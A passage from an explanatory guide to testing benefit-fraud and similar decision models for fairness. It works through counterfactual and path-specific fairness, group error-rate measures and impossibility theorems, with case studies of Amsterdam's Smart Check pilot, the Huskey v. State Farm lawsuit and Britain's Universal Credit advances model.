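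*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) describes the test as comparing two hypothetical people with the same background factors but different traits. The test applies to each individual because, as Kusner and colleagues point out, a trait could make a model treat half of a group much worse and the other half much better, with no average effect.

A model is guaranteed to be counterfactually fair if it uses only facts that the trait does not influence. These can include inferred background factors, but inferring them may require the trait itself. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with an invented car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges people of that race. If the insurer also knows the driver's race,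 it can allow for the difference in taste, so that colour indicates only aggressive driving. Leaving race out therefore creates the unfairness in this example, but using it might break the law on direct discrimination.

Kusner and colleagues also tried the method on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades. They assumed that race and sex affected both admission test scores and earlier grades, so they could not use those scores or grades directly as inputs. Instead, they inferred a background factor, which they called knowledge, and based their predictions on it. The typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. A version with stronger assumptions had an error of 0.918.

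The researchers then simulated students with a different race. The predictions of the model that left out race and sex still shifted, though less than those of the model that used all the inputs. Changing sex made little difference, because their causal model linked sex only weakly to the two scores. The simulated students came from the causal model the researchers had assumed, so the experiment could not show whether that causal model was correct.

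### Choosing which causal paths count

Region affects the claimant's score through the branch and the late payroll. Counterfactual fairness rules out both effects, but an organisation may consider some effects of a trait acceptable. For example, the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) treats the effect of sex on Berkeley admissions as fair when it comes through choice of department, though others dispute this.

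*Path-specific* fairness lets the analyst choose. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) explains how to compute it. The analyst works through the causal graph from causes to effects, passing on the changed value of the trait along the paths under test and the actual value along all the others. Testing every path at once gives counterfactual fairness again. For the South claimant, the choice of paths changes the result:

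| Paths that carry the change to North | *B* | *T* | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the actual claim) | 17 | 15 | 79 | Yes |
| Branch only | 13 | 15 | 71 | Yes |
| Late payroll only | 17 | 5 | 69 | No |
| Both | 13 | 5 | 61 | No |

The agency's specification does not accept a tax mismatch caused only by late filing as a legitimate reason, so the agency should test both paths. It would then find that the model flagged this claimant because of where they live. An agency that accepts every tax mismatch as a legitimate reason would test only the branch path, and would find that region added 8 points to the score but did not decide the flag.

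Some inputs carry both acceptable and unacceptable effects. Suppose the bank opened its South branches recently, so many accounts there are new. Account age is an allowed input, but its value now depends partly on region, through the branch. If the tester holds account age at its actual value, that part of the region's effect stays in the comparison. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) concludes that a fair prediction cannot use such inputs unadjusted. The analyst has to remove the part that came through the unfair path, which requires another equation and more assumptions.

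### Equations that no data can check

The claimant's result depends on the assumption that region influences the choice of branch. The agency's records could show exactly the same link between region and branch if many people had instead moved to the South to work for the large employer and used the branch next to its offices. In that case, a claimant who moved house but kept the same job would keep the same branch, so changing the region would leave *B* at 17.

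The agency could investigate this by following people who move. Other assumptions are beyond the reach of any evidence. Suppose *U* is spread evenly around zero and has the same distribution in both regions. Then the equation

*B* = 10 + 4*A* + (1 − 2*A*)*U*

produces exactly the same pattern of branches in each region as the original one. It would do so even if the agency could assign people to regions at random. But it gives a different answer for the South claimant. In the South, *B* = 14 − *U*, so a value of 17 means that *U* is −3. In the North, *B* = 10 + *U*, which gives 7. With only the branch path under test, the score is now 30 + 14 + 15 = 59, and the flag disappears. The original equation gave 71 and kept the flag.

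The new equation has the strange implication that people who use an unusually high-fraud branch in the South would have used an unusually low-fraud one in the North. Most analysts would reject it, but they would be relying on judgement, because nobody can observe the same person living in both regions at once. Kusner and colleagues accept that such equations are "in general unfalsifiable" and recommend treating them as provisional. When several causal models are plausible, a tester can run the calculation under each. A verdict that holds under all of them is much more convincing than one that depends on a single equation.

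### Counterfactual invariance and what it implies

Veitch and colleagues looked for consequences of counterfactual fairness that testers could check in ordinary data. They start from a more general requirement. Let *Z* be a factor that should not influence the model *f*, and let *X*(*z*) be the inputs that the model would have received if *Z* had been *z*. The model is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

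*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*)) for all values *z* and *z′*,

except possibly in cases that have zero probability. When *Z* is a protected trait, this is equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

Testers cannot check the equation directly, because they see only one version of each person's record. But Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant model must leave a particular statistical pattern, or signature, in the data. The signature depends on how the data came about:

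| How the data came about | What must be true of an invariant model |
|---|---|
| The label causes the inputs | Among cases with the same true label, scores are independent of *Z* |
| The inputs cause the label, and *Z* and the label may share an unobserved cause, but neither affects which cases enter the data | Scores are independent of *Z* overall |
| The inputs cause the label, and *Z* and the label affect which cases enter the data but share no unobserved cause | Among cases with the same true label, scores are independent of *Z* |

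The last row also requires that, once the analyst knows *Z* and the part of the inputs that *Z* does not affect, the remaining inputs do not help predict the label.

Their examples come from online reviews. A reviewer's opinion of a film causes the words of the review, so a model that predicts star ratings from text belongs in the top row. The text of a product review affects how many readers mark it as helpful, so a model that predicts those votes belongs in one of the other two rows. Book reviews might be more cheerful than clothing reviews, and book buyers might also click "helpful" more readily. Product type would then be a shared cause of tone and votes. A dataset that included only films with at least 100 reviews could create a selection effect, if horror films rarely got that many unless they were excellent.

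The signatures differ because an invariant model can use only the part of the inputs that *Z* does not affect. If the label causes the inputs, this part can still be related to *Z* through the label. For example, if fraud were more common in the South, even a model unaffected by region should give higher scores there on average. This relationship disappears when the tester compares only honest claimants with each other, or only fraudulent ones. If the inputs cause the label, a shared cause of *Z* and the label does not connect *Z* to this part of the inputs, so the scores should be independent of *Z* overall.

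Fraud fits the top row fairly well. Hiding wages causes a mismatch with tax records, and planning a false claim may lead someone to open a new account. An invariant model should therefore give honest claimants the same distribution of scores in the North and the South, and likewise for fraudulent claimants. The original claims model fails this check because it flags 108 of 5,880 honest claims in the North (1.8%) and 288 of 3,920 in the South (7.3%). If the causal assumption is right, the model is not invariant to region, but this check can't determine whether postcode, branch or the late payroll is responsible.

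In lending, low income and heavy debts help to cause default, so the middle row may be more suitable. Benefit fraud also has causes, such as a debt crisis that drives someone to hide wages. A model whose inputs include both causes and effects of fraud doesn't fit any row neatly, and applying the wrong row's check can lead testers to reject a good model. Suppose 2% of claims in the North and 4% in the South are fraudulent, and a model flags 90% of frauds and 2% of honest claims in both regions. It passes the top row's check but fails the middle row's, because it flags 3.8% of all claims in the North and 5.5% in the South. Forcing those two rates to match would mean missing more fraud in the South or investigating more honest people in the North. The running example avoids this conflict because fraud is equally common in both regions.

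Even with the right causal assumption, a model can show the signature without being invariant, because the signature doesn't reveal whether each individual's score would stay the same. Suppose half of the honest claimants in each region have new bank accounts. A model gives these claimants 60 points in the North and 40 in the South, and it gives those with old accounts 40 in the North and 60 in the South. In both regions, half of the honest claimants score 60 and half score 40, so the distributions match. Yet each claimant would get a different score if they lived in the other region and kept the same account.

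Veitch and colleagues give other reasons for the gap. The data may not include every value of *Z*, such as a third region where the agency has not yet used the model. An analyst may also leave out a shared cause of *Z* and the inputs. For instance, an industry that attracts workers to the South might also keep unusually tidy payroll records. Lower scores for its workers could hide a penalty for living in the South. A failed check is therefore evidence against a model if the causal assumption holds, but a pass shows only that the data are compatible with invariance.

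### Matching real people

Causal equations are hard to defend, so some testers compare real people instead. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, pair each loan applicant with the most similar applicant from the other group who has the same recorded outcome. They measure similarity using only financial facts they consider legitimate, and the method can reject a pair if the two people are too different. Because both people are real, the method avoids the implausible combinations that come from changing one field.

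They applied this to German credit records, American census data and American mortgage applications from 2024. They compared the predictions for each pair and the feature attributions, which divide each score among the inputs. In the German data, a standard neural network gave about 68% of people the same prediction as their match but noticeably different attributions. Training the network to give matched people similar attributions reduced this share to 17%. For three methods designed to equalise error rates between men and women, the share was about 90%. In the mortgage data, training for similar attributions reduced the share from about half to 1%.

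Popoola and Sheppard interpret these differences as hidden bias, but matched people still differ in many ways besides group. A model that ignored gender could produce different attributions for two people with different savings or jobs. The researchers acknowledge that imperfect matches leave some difference even in a model that treats everyone alike. A good control is to pair people within the same group as well. The results would then suggest that group matters only if attributions differ more within mixed pairs than within same-group pairs.

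The facts used to match people also affect what the test can find. In the German data, Popoola and Sheppard matched people on age, which American lending law protects. If a model penalised older applicants and women tended to be younger, matching on age would hide the penalty's effect on the comparison between men and women.

For the retrained claims model, the agency could match South and North claims on the amount, tax mismatch and account age. If the matches are close, any difference in scores must come from the branch. But this comparison holds the mismatch fixed, so it misses the effect of the late payroll, just as the "branch only" row did for the South claimant. To capture that effect, the agency would have to match on undeclared wages instead of the raw mismatch, but it may not know those wages.

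Matching claimants on every input, including the branch, would make the test useless, because the retrained model gives identical scores to identical inputs and would pass however much it relied on branch. Kusner and colleagues explain why such pairs are not counterfactuals. A South claimant with *B* = 17 has a background factor of 3, whereas a North claimant with the same *B* has one of 7. Their inputs match only because the difference in background offsets the difference in region. A counterfactually fair model that scored people on *U* would give these two claimants different scores, and so would fail a test that required equal ones.

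### Neutralising several proxies together

Another substitute is to give everyone the same value for a suspect input and leave the model unchanged. Hurlin and colleagues used this to repair the decision tree that failed their fairness test. Recording every applicant as having no telephone removed the significant gap between men and women and reduced AUC only from 0.839 to 0.833, a much smaller loss than from dropping account status and retraining.

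Part of the success may be luck. Hurlin and colleagues tried many inputs and values until they found ones that passed, and they used the same 1,000 loans to train the model, choose the repair and test it. Having a telephone was also only weakly related to gender. In a second dataset, of credit card clients in Taiwan, they tested a model on 8,575 people not used to train it. Setting everyone's previous payment to the same value again removed the significant gap, and AUC fell only from 0.770 to 0.767. But they chose that value using the same 8,575 people. A stronger test would choose the value first and then try it on new clients.

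Neutralising one input at a time can miss proxies when either one is enough to produce the same effect. Suppose a model adds a 12-point penalty if either the postcode or the branch is in the South. When both are in the South, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so a test reveals it only by changing both.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, changes a set of protected inputs together. The method gives every candidate the same baseline values for these inputs, scores them again and records whether the decision changes. This takes two scores per candidate and no causal model. Although Barach designed the method for hiring software, the main test used census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for a successful job application. Barach trained a simple model on education, working hours, type of employer, sex, race and whether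 the person was at least 40, then audited it on 14,653 people.

Neutralising sex, race and age changed 8.0% of decisions. Before correction, women succeeded at 0.078 times the rate of men. Replacing each changed decision with its neutralised version raised this ratio to 0.449, and raised the ratio for non-white people compared with white people from 0.386 to 0.582. American enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, and both corrected ratios are well below that. Barach attributes the remaining gap to the inputs that counted as merit, such as education and working hours, which are related to sex and race.

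The improvement also came largely from rejecting people who had previously succeeded. Only 0.9% of all candidates went from rejection to success, so about 7.1% must have gone from success to rejection. The overall success rate would drop from 12.8% to about 6.6%. Barach's figures imply that the rate for men would fall from about 18% to 8%, while the rate for women would rise from about 1% to 4%. An employer that looked only at the ratio would miss that the change had mostly taken opportunities away from men.

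Barach also audited a model trained on COMPAS records, where a favourable decision meant a low assessed risk of reoffending. Neutralising race changed 2.7% of decisions, nearly all of them to the person's benefit. Correcting those decisions raised the ratio for black defendants compared with white ones from 0.645 to 0.703.

For the benefits agency, the equivalent test gives every claim the same postcode and the same branch. This suits the agency's specification, which bars both inputs completely, but the result can differ from the causal calculation. Setting the South claimant's branch to the North average of 10 gives a score of 30 + 20 + 15 = 65, so the claim is no longer flagged. The causal model gave a branch value of 13 and a score of 71 because it kept the claimant's own tendency to use a higher-fraud branch, which neutralising removes along with the effect of region.

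The test can only cover proxies that someone has listed. Suppose the agency adds the claimant's phone network as an input, and one network has coverage only in the South. The model could then infer region from the network even when postcode and branch are neutralised. The agency should therefore repeat its search for inputs that predict region whenever it changes the model's inputs.

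## Comparing flags and errors between groups

The agency can also leave its claims unchanged and compare the model's flags and mistakes across regions. Unlike the swap tests, counting mistakes requires knowing which claims were fraudulent. The figures below assume, as before, that the labels are true.

### Four measures for two regions

Four measures of the original claims model's results differ between the regions.

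| Measure | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate (flagged claims ÷ all claims) | 180 ÷ 6,000 = 3% | 360 ÷ 4,000 = 9% |
| False positive rate (honest claims flagged ÷ all honest claims) | 108 ÷ 5,880 = 1.8% | 288 ÷ 3,920 = 7.3% |
| Hit rate (frauds flagged ÷ all flagged claims) | 72 ÷ 180 = 40% | 72 ÷ 360 = 20% |
| Fraud caught (frauds flagged ÷ all frauds) | 72 ÷ 120 = 60% | 72 ÷ 80 = 90% |

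The flag rate measures the total burden of investigation, such as late payments and demands for bank statements, whether or not the claimant did anything wrong. The false positive rate is the risk that an honest person is flagged, which is four times as high in the South as in the North. The hit rate indicates how strongly a flag suggests fraud. In the South, four out of five investigations burden an honest person, which also wastes the investigators' time. The share of fraud caught indicates how much money the agency loses and how evenly it enforces the rules. Someone who cheats in the North has a 40% chance of escaping a flag, compared with 10% in the South.

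The agency can work out flag rates from the model's decisions alone, and hit rates once it has investigated the flagged claims. The other two measures also depend on how many unflagged claims were fraudulent, which agencies rarely know.

### What the impossibility results prove

The measures are tied together by arithmetic. Write *p* for a group's base rate, *t* for the share of fraud caught, *f* for the false positive rate and *h* for the hit rate. Caught frauds make up *pt* of all claims and honest flagged claims make up (1 − *p*)*f*, so *h* = *pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]. Rearranging gives

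*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *h*) / *h*] × *t*.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this equation to show that if two groups have different base rates, a model that catches some fraud and wrongly flags some honest people cannot have the same hit rate, false positive rate and share of fraud caught in both groups. If *h* and *t* are the same in both, *f* has to differ because *p* does. In the claims model, *p* is 2% in both regions, so the equation does not force any of the gaps in the table, and a better model could close them all.

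*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proves a related result about scores, before anyone applies a threshold. It considers three conditions:

- the scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people who score 30% are fraudulent;
- honest people have the same average score in each group;
- fraudulent people have the same average score in each group.

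All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. To see why, let *x* be the average score of honest people and *y* that of fraudulent people. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to its number of frauds. Dividing by the size of the group gives

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*.

Each group gives one equation of this form. When the two base rates differ, the only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so every honest person scores 0 and every fraudulent person scores 1.

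According to *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), calibrated scores do not rule out equal error rates, although many people take the theorem to mean that they do. The theorem concerns the scores themselves, while error rates concern the yes-or-no decisions that a threshold produces. For example, suppose that 2% of claims in the North and 4% in the South are fraudulent, and that a model catches 90% of the fraud in both. The agency tries three versions, which treat the North identically but wrongly flag different numbers of honest people in the South.

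| | False positive rate | Flag rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, every version | 2% | 3.8% | 48% |
| South, version A | 8% | 11.3% | 32% |
| South, version B | 4% | 7.4% | 48% |
| South, version C | 2% | 5.5% | 65% |

Version C makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate in both regions, and its scores can still be calibrated. It could score flagged claims at 48% in the North and 65% in the South, and unflagged claims at 0.2% and 0.4%. A threshold of 30% would then produce these decisions. The theorem still holds because the average score of honest claimants differs between the regions, at 1.2% in the North and 1.7% in the South.

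In the table, moving from version A to version B narrows every gap between the groups. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, therefore makes a common overstatement when it writes that, if base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another". The conflict appears only in the move from version B to version C, which closes the gap in false positive rates but opens one of 17 percentage points in hit rates. The results rule out equality on every measure at once, but a model that performs badly for one group may have plenty of room to improve on all of them.

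### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam faced these choices with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to send to investigators. Design began in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over nearly 35,000 parents wrongly accused after claiming childcare benefits. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

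Smart Check had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. None was a protected trait, and the designers left out postcodes because these can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so that staff can see what raised or lowered a score. Scores above 0.56 led to further investigation.

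The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, whose labels could reflect the investigators' prejudices. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

Lighthouse Reports obtained results for the first version:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
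| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Hit rate | 66.67% | 60.40% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |

Dutch applicants fared worse on the hit rate, since flags on them were more often mistaken, but non-Dutch applicants did on every other measure. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones in these data were worth investigating. Because these base rates differ so much, the city could not have equalised every measure.

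The city chose to equalise the measure in the last row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. It wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly, and thought that using the hit rate would focus too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

The city's choice of measure made the gap look smaller. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who had done nothing to warrant investigation, the non-Dutch were 70% more likely to be flagged. The city's measure divides the wrongful flags by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating, so a group with a larger share of those people gets a lower figure. In the claims model the two measures hardly differ, because 98% of claimants are honest.

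For a fuller trial, the city ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

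### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the bias by nationality with reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. A common formula sets the weight of a case to

(share of cases in its group × share of cases with its label) ÷ share of cases with both.

Suppose that of 1,000 past cases, 400 involve people with a non-Western nationality and 600 involve people with a Western one, and that 240 cases in each group are labelled "investigation worthy". That is 60% of the non-Western cases, 40% of the Western ones and 48% overall. The non-Western cases with this label get a weight of 0.4 × 0.48 ÷ 0.24 = 0.8, and the Western ones get 0.6 × 0.48 ÷ 0.24 = 1.2. Among cases with the opposite label, the weights are 1.3 for non-Western people and about 0.87 for Western people. In the weighted data, 48% of each group is "investigation worthy", so nationality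 alone no longer helps predict the label. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions.

This removes the link between nationality and the label, whether that link came from prejudiced investigators or from a real difference in the applications. The formula also does not include false positives, so the city still had to test whether the new model's mistakes were spread more evenly across groups.

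On the applications from 2021 and 2022, reweighting made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in hit rates grew substantially. The first version had also given full-time parents a higher false positive rate than people without children, and reweighting widened this gap, which the city had not examined.

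Equal results by nationality do not guarantee equal results for smaller groups. A model that wrongly flags 10% of both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants could still wrongly flag 15% of non-Dutch women and 5% of non-Dutch men. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, warned it about this kind of problem. Testers can in principle check every combination of traits, but the groups soon become too small for reliable figures.

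### The live pilot

The city used the reweighted model on incoming applications from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, gives the dates as April to July. An enforcement officer checked each flag before a full investigation began, and another employee made the final decision on the benefit.

The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and its bias reversed. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Its performance also fell. The city had built the model to reduce investigations, but it led to more of them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

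In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on advice from the consultancy Deloitte. The city last updated the register entry in September 2025. It marked the model as out of use but kept the claim that the model treated almost all groups more equally than the existing process did.

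### Possible causes of the reversal

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the cases the model was trained on were "investigation worthy", so its scores were probably too high for ordinary applications. Raising the threshold would have fixed the extra investigations, but not necessarily the bias.

The correction may have been too strong for the new applicants. Reweighting offset a link between nationality and the label in past investigations. If that link was weaker among people applying in 2023, the same correction would have biased the model against Dutch applicants. Because the city had reweighted by nationality alone, this would explain the change for women only if sex and nationality were related to the same inputs.

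The threshold may also have affected who was wrongly flagged. Suppose many honest men score above 0.8 and many honest women score between 0.5 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.8 would wrongly flag more men, while one of 0.5 could wrongly flag more women. A threshold that is effectively lower for new applications can therefore reverse a gap even if the model scores each application as before.

Chance could also explain the difference. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher risk for women would mean it had wrongly flagged 98 of them. Even if men and women faced the same risk, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The city would have needed a longer pilot to tell a lasting bias from a temporary one.

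The people judging the flags may also have changed their standards. The earlier rechecks had no consequences for applicants, but the pilot's rechecks did. A stricter or more lenient standard for "investigation worthy" would change every error rate.

### Repeating the tests in use

Swapping the postcode on a given claim will have the same result next year if the model stays the same, but group measures can still change because they also depend on who applies and where the agency sets its threshold. For example, a new employer in the North that filed its payroll late could raise the claims model's false positive rate in that region within months.

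The benefits agency should therefore recalculate the four measures at regular intervals, and whenever it retrains the model or moves the threshold. It also has to allow for chance. If it checks 500 honest claims from the North each month and the false positive rate is 1.8%, it should expect nine mistaken flags a month, but chance could easily produce anything from three to 15. Combining several months gives a steadier figure, but the agency may then discover a problem later.

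Comparing the model with the process it replaced is just as useful. Amsterdam had this comparison before its pilot but not during it because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening. An agency can keep the comparison by sending a random share of new cases to caseworkers and the rest to the model, then comparing the two sets of results over the same months.

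### What Amsterdam and its critics concluded

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model, but he acknowledged the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. Groot Wassink told the council that continuing would have been very hard to justify. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser on the project, later said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again and had perhaps started with a system that was too complicated.

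The Participation Council, an advisory committee of welfare recipients and advocates, had opposed Smart Check from the start. In March 2022 it wrote that using an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its earlier comments had persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but better inputs could not resolve the objection that the city should not score applicants at all. De Zwart shares that view and suggests the city look instead for people who are entitled to benefits but do not claim them.

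Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping the model did not end the bias. The city went back to caseworkers, whose mistakes had fallen more heavily on women and Dutch people, just as the model's did in the pilot. This is a good reason to test the caseworkers as rigorously as the model, but a weaker reason to have kept Smart Check, because it had shown no clear advantage in accuracy or fairness when the city stopped it.

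### What a gap shows about a model's reasons

Smart Check never received an applicant's nationality, so a tester who changed it on an application would have found no effect on the score. Yet the first version's mistakes fell much more heavily on non-Dutch people. Comparing groups can reveal the combined effect of many inputs, including proxies that nobody has listed, but it cannot show which inputs are responsible. For example, honest non-Dutch applicants might have had more registered addresses or more complicated finances.

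Looking at several measures together narrows the possible explanations. In the claims model, the South has more false positives, more fraud caught and a lower hit rate. More fraud in the South would explain a higher flag rate, but it would not by itself explain why honest people there are more likely to be flagged. This pattern would be expected if South claims received extra points, which has much the same effect as a lower threshold for the South. Both a postcode penalty and the late payroll would add such points, so telling them apart requires a test like the postcode swap.

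Equal results don't prove that a model decides for good reasons either. Amsterdam's reweighting nearly equalised the false positive shares, but the model still judged people by the same 15 inputs. If it flagged an applicant for a bad reason, similar false positive shares across groups did not help that applicant.

### How outsiders can run these comparisons

Journalists could examine Smart Check because Amsterdam cooperated. After Lighthouse Reports filed a public records request in January 2023, the city handed over its documents, its code and several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned only totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes. The totals covered eight ways of grouping applicants, in the training data, the trial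 on earlier applications and the live pilot, before and after reweighting.

This protects privacy but requires trust, because the city could have sent false figures. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that it had, and the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports. But city staff could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and their new figures for the reweighted model did not exactly match their published ones. Outsiders can reduce the need for trust by asking for overlapping totals. For instance, the flagged men and women should add up to the same total as the flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Outsiders can also send invented records with known answers to check that the staff run the tests correctly.

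Outsiders have much less information when an organisation resists. In December 2022 Jacqueline Huskey sued State Farm, the largest home insurer in the United States, under the Fair Housing Act. She and a second plaintiff, Riian Wynn, allege that the company's fraud-screening algorithms subject Black homeowners' claims to more scrutiny than white homeowners' claims. State Farm denies this, according to Bailey's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias*.

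The plaintiffs had no access to State Farm's decisions, so they relied on a 2021 survey by the polling company YouGov of 648 white and 151 Black policyholders in six Midwestern states. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) reports these differences:

| | White policyholders | Black policyholders |
|---|---|---|
| Received payment within a month | 39% | 30% |
| Had to supply extra paperwork | 46% | 64% |
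| Dealt with staff three or more times | 49% | 58% |

The complaint also compares Wynn with a white neighbour. A storm damaged their attached homes, both insured by State Farm, and Wynn's claim took about three months longer to process. This comparison controls for the storm and the type of home, but a single pair cannot show a general pattern.

The survey is evidence that people had unequal experiences, but only indirect evidence about an algorithm. It recorded what happened to people after they filed claims and could not separate the effects of a model's flags from those of staff decisions. Larger or more complicated claims might also take longer, and the complaint does not state whether the survey adjusted for that.

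In September 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois let part of the case proceed. Its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) explains that at this early stage the plaintiffs needed only a "plausible—rather than airtight" statistical gap. To win, they will have to connect the gap to a specific policy, because the Supreme Court does not allow liability for a statistical gap alone.

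The next stage is discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other. In February 2024 the court limited the first phase to the algorithmic tools that State Farm uses to sort suspicious or complex claims from simple ones, and reserved statistical data on claims for a second phase. It told the parties to identify those tools before examining how they work and how staff use them, because the plaintiffs did not know whether any existed and State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". The plaintiffs had also sought evidence from seven outside companies, but the court put those demands on hold while it considered State Farm's request for protection. In January 2025 the court granted that request, though not permanently, and refused most of the plaintiffs' request for more disclosure, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry*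 (2025). Discovery was still under way on 19 February 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*.

Other plaintiffs have had more success in obtaining algorithms. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Mahon Scoles (2026) reviewed American rulings and found that courts often order companies to disclose their algorithms, under protective orders that keep trade secrets confidential. Mahon Scoles argues that avoiding an early dismissal is harder, especially in courts that require plaintiffs to show that a policy created the underlying inequality rather than merely reflected it. Huskey and Wynn avoided early dismissal, but they were still seeking evidence more than three years after the suit began.

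Amsterdam's arrangement could help in such cases. A court could order an insurer to run the plaintiffs' tests on its own claims and return totals by group, without revealing customers' records or the code. According to the complaint, State Farm's website lists race among the data it collects. If those records are incomplete, the parties would have to guess race from names and addresses, which is less reliable.

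## Checking flags against outcomes and questioning the labels

An outcome test checks a model's flags against what investigators later find. The original claims model flags claims from the South three times as often as claims from the North, but only 20% of its flags in the South are right, compared with 40% in the North. This suggests that the model flags people in the South on weaker evidence.

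### The outcome test

The test goes back to Gary Becker, an American economist whose 1957 book *The Economics of Discrimination* treated prejudice as something people pay for. Becker later applied the idea to mortgages. A bank that dislikes lending to a minority will turn away some good minority applicants and accept only the safest. Those borrowers should then default less often than the bank's other borrowers. Becker thought this was better evidence of discrimination than a gap in refusal rates, which could reflect differences in income or debt.

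A lower hit rate for fraud flags in one group is a warning sign, because if an agency flags that group on weaker evidence, a larger share of those flags will be mistaken. The test needs outcomes only for flagged cases.

A model usually applies one threshold to everybody, so a lower bar for one group means that the scores overstate that group's risk.

### When groups differ in their spread of risk

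The hit rate is an average over all flagged claims, including those far above the threshold, whereas the height of the bar depends only on the claims close to it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. It means that even the claims model's results could have come from an even-handed rule. Suppose the agency knew the true chance of fraud for every claim:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
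| Higher-risk claims | 180, each with a 40% risk | 360, each with a 20% risk |
| Lower-risk claims | 5,820, each with a 0.8% risk | 3,640, each with a 0.2% risk |
| Average risk | 2% | 2% |

If the agency flags every claim with a risk above 10%, it will flag 180 claims in the North and 360 in the South, and can expect to find 72 frauds in each region. The hit rates are 40% and 20%, the same as in the claims model, even though the agency applied the same threshold to everyone. The regions have the same average risk and differ only in how that risk is spread across claims.

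The test can also miss a threshold that really is lower in one region. Suppose the agency flags North claims with a risk above 30% and South claims with a risk above 15%. In the North it flags 180 claims with a 40% risk. In the South it flags 60 claims with a 60% risk and 60 with a 20% risk. Both hit rates are 40%, but the 60 South claimants with a 20% risk would not have been investigated in the North.

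A better version of the test compares claims just above the threshold. If 25% of North claims scoring between 70 and 75 are fraudulent, but only 10% of South claims with those scores are, the model overstates risk in the South at the point where it affects decisions. But few claims fall in such a narrow band. With 40 from each region, a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in ten.

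Even this version cannot show that the model's reasons are good. Suppose the 360 higher-risk South claims come partly from people hiding wages and partly from honest people affected by the late payroll. Based on the model's inputs, each claim does carry a 20% risk, so the threshold is the same as in the North. But the honest claimants are under investigation because of late filing, which the agency's specification rejects as a reason.

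### Britain's model for Universal Credit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can request an advance, which they later repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to estimate the chance that a request is fraudulent, and refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them.

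In July 2025 the department published a fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It paid 1.4 million advances that year, worth £0.8 billion. The assessment uses two measures:

- risking disparity compares the share of requests that the model rated high risk, which is the flag rate;
- outcome disparity compares the share of those high-risk requests that an employee then refused, which DWP treats as the hit rate.

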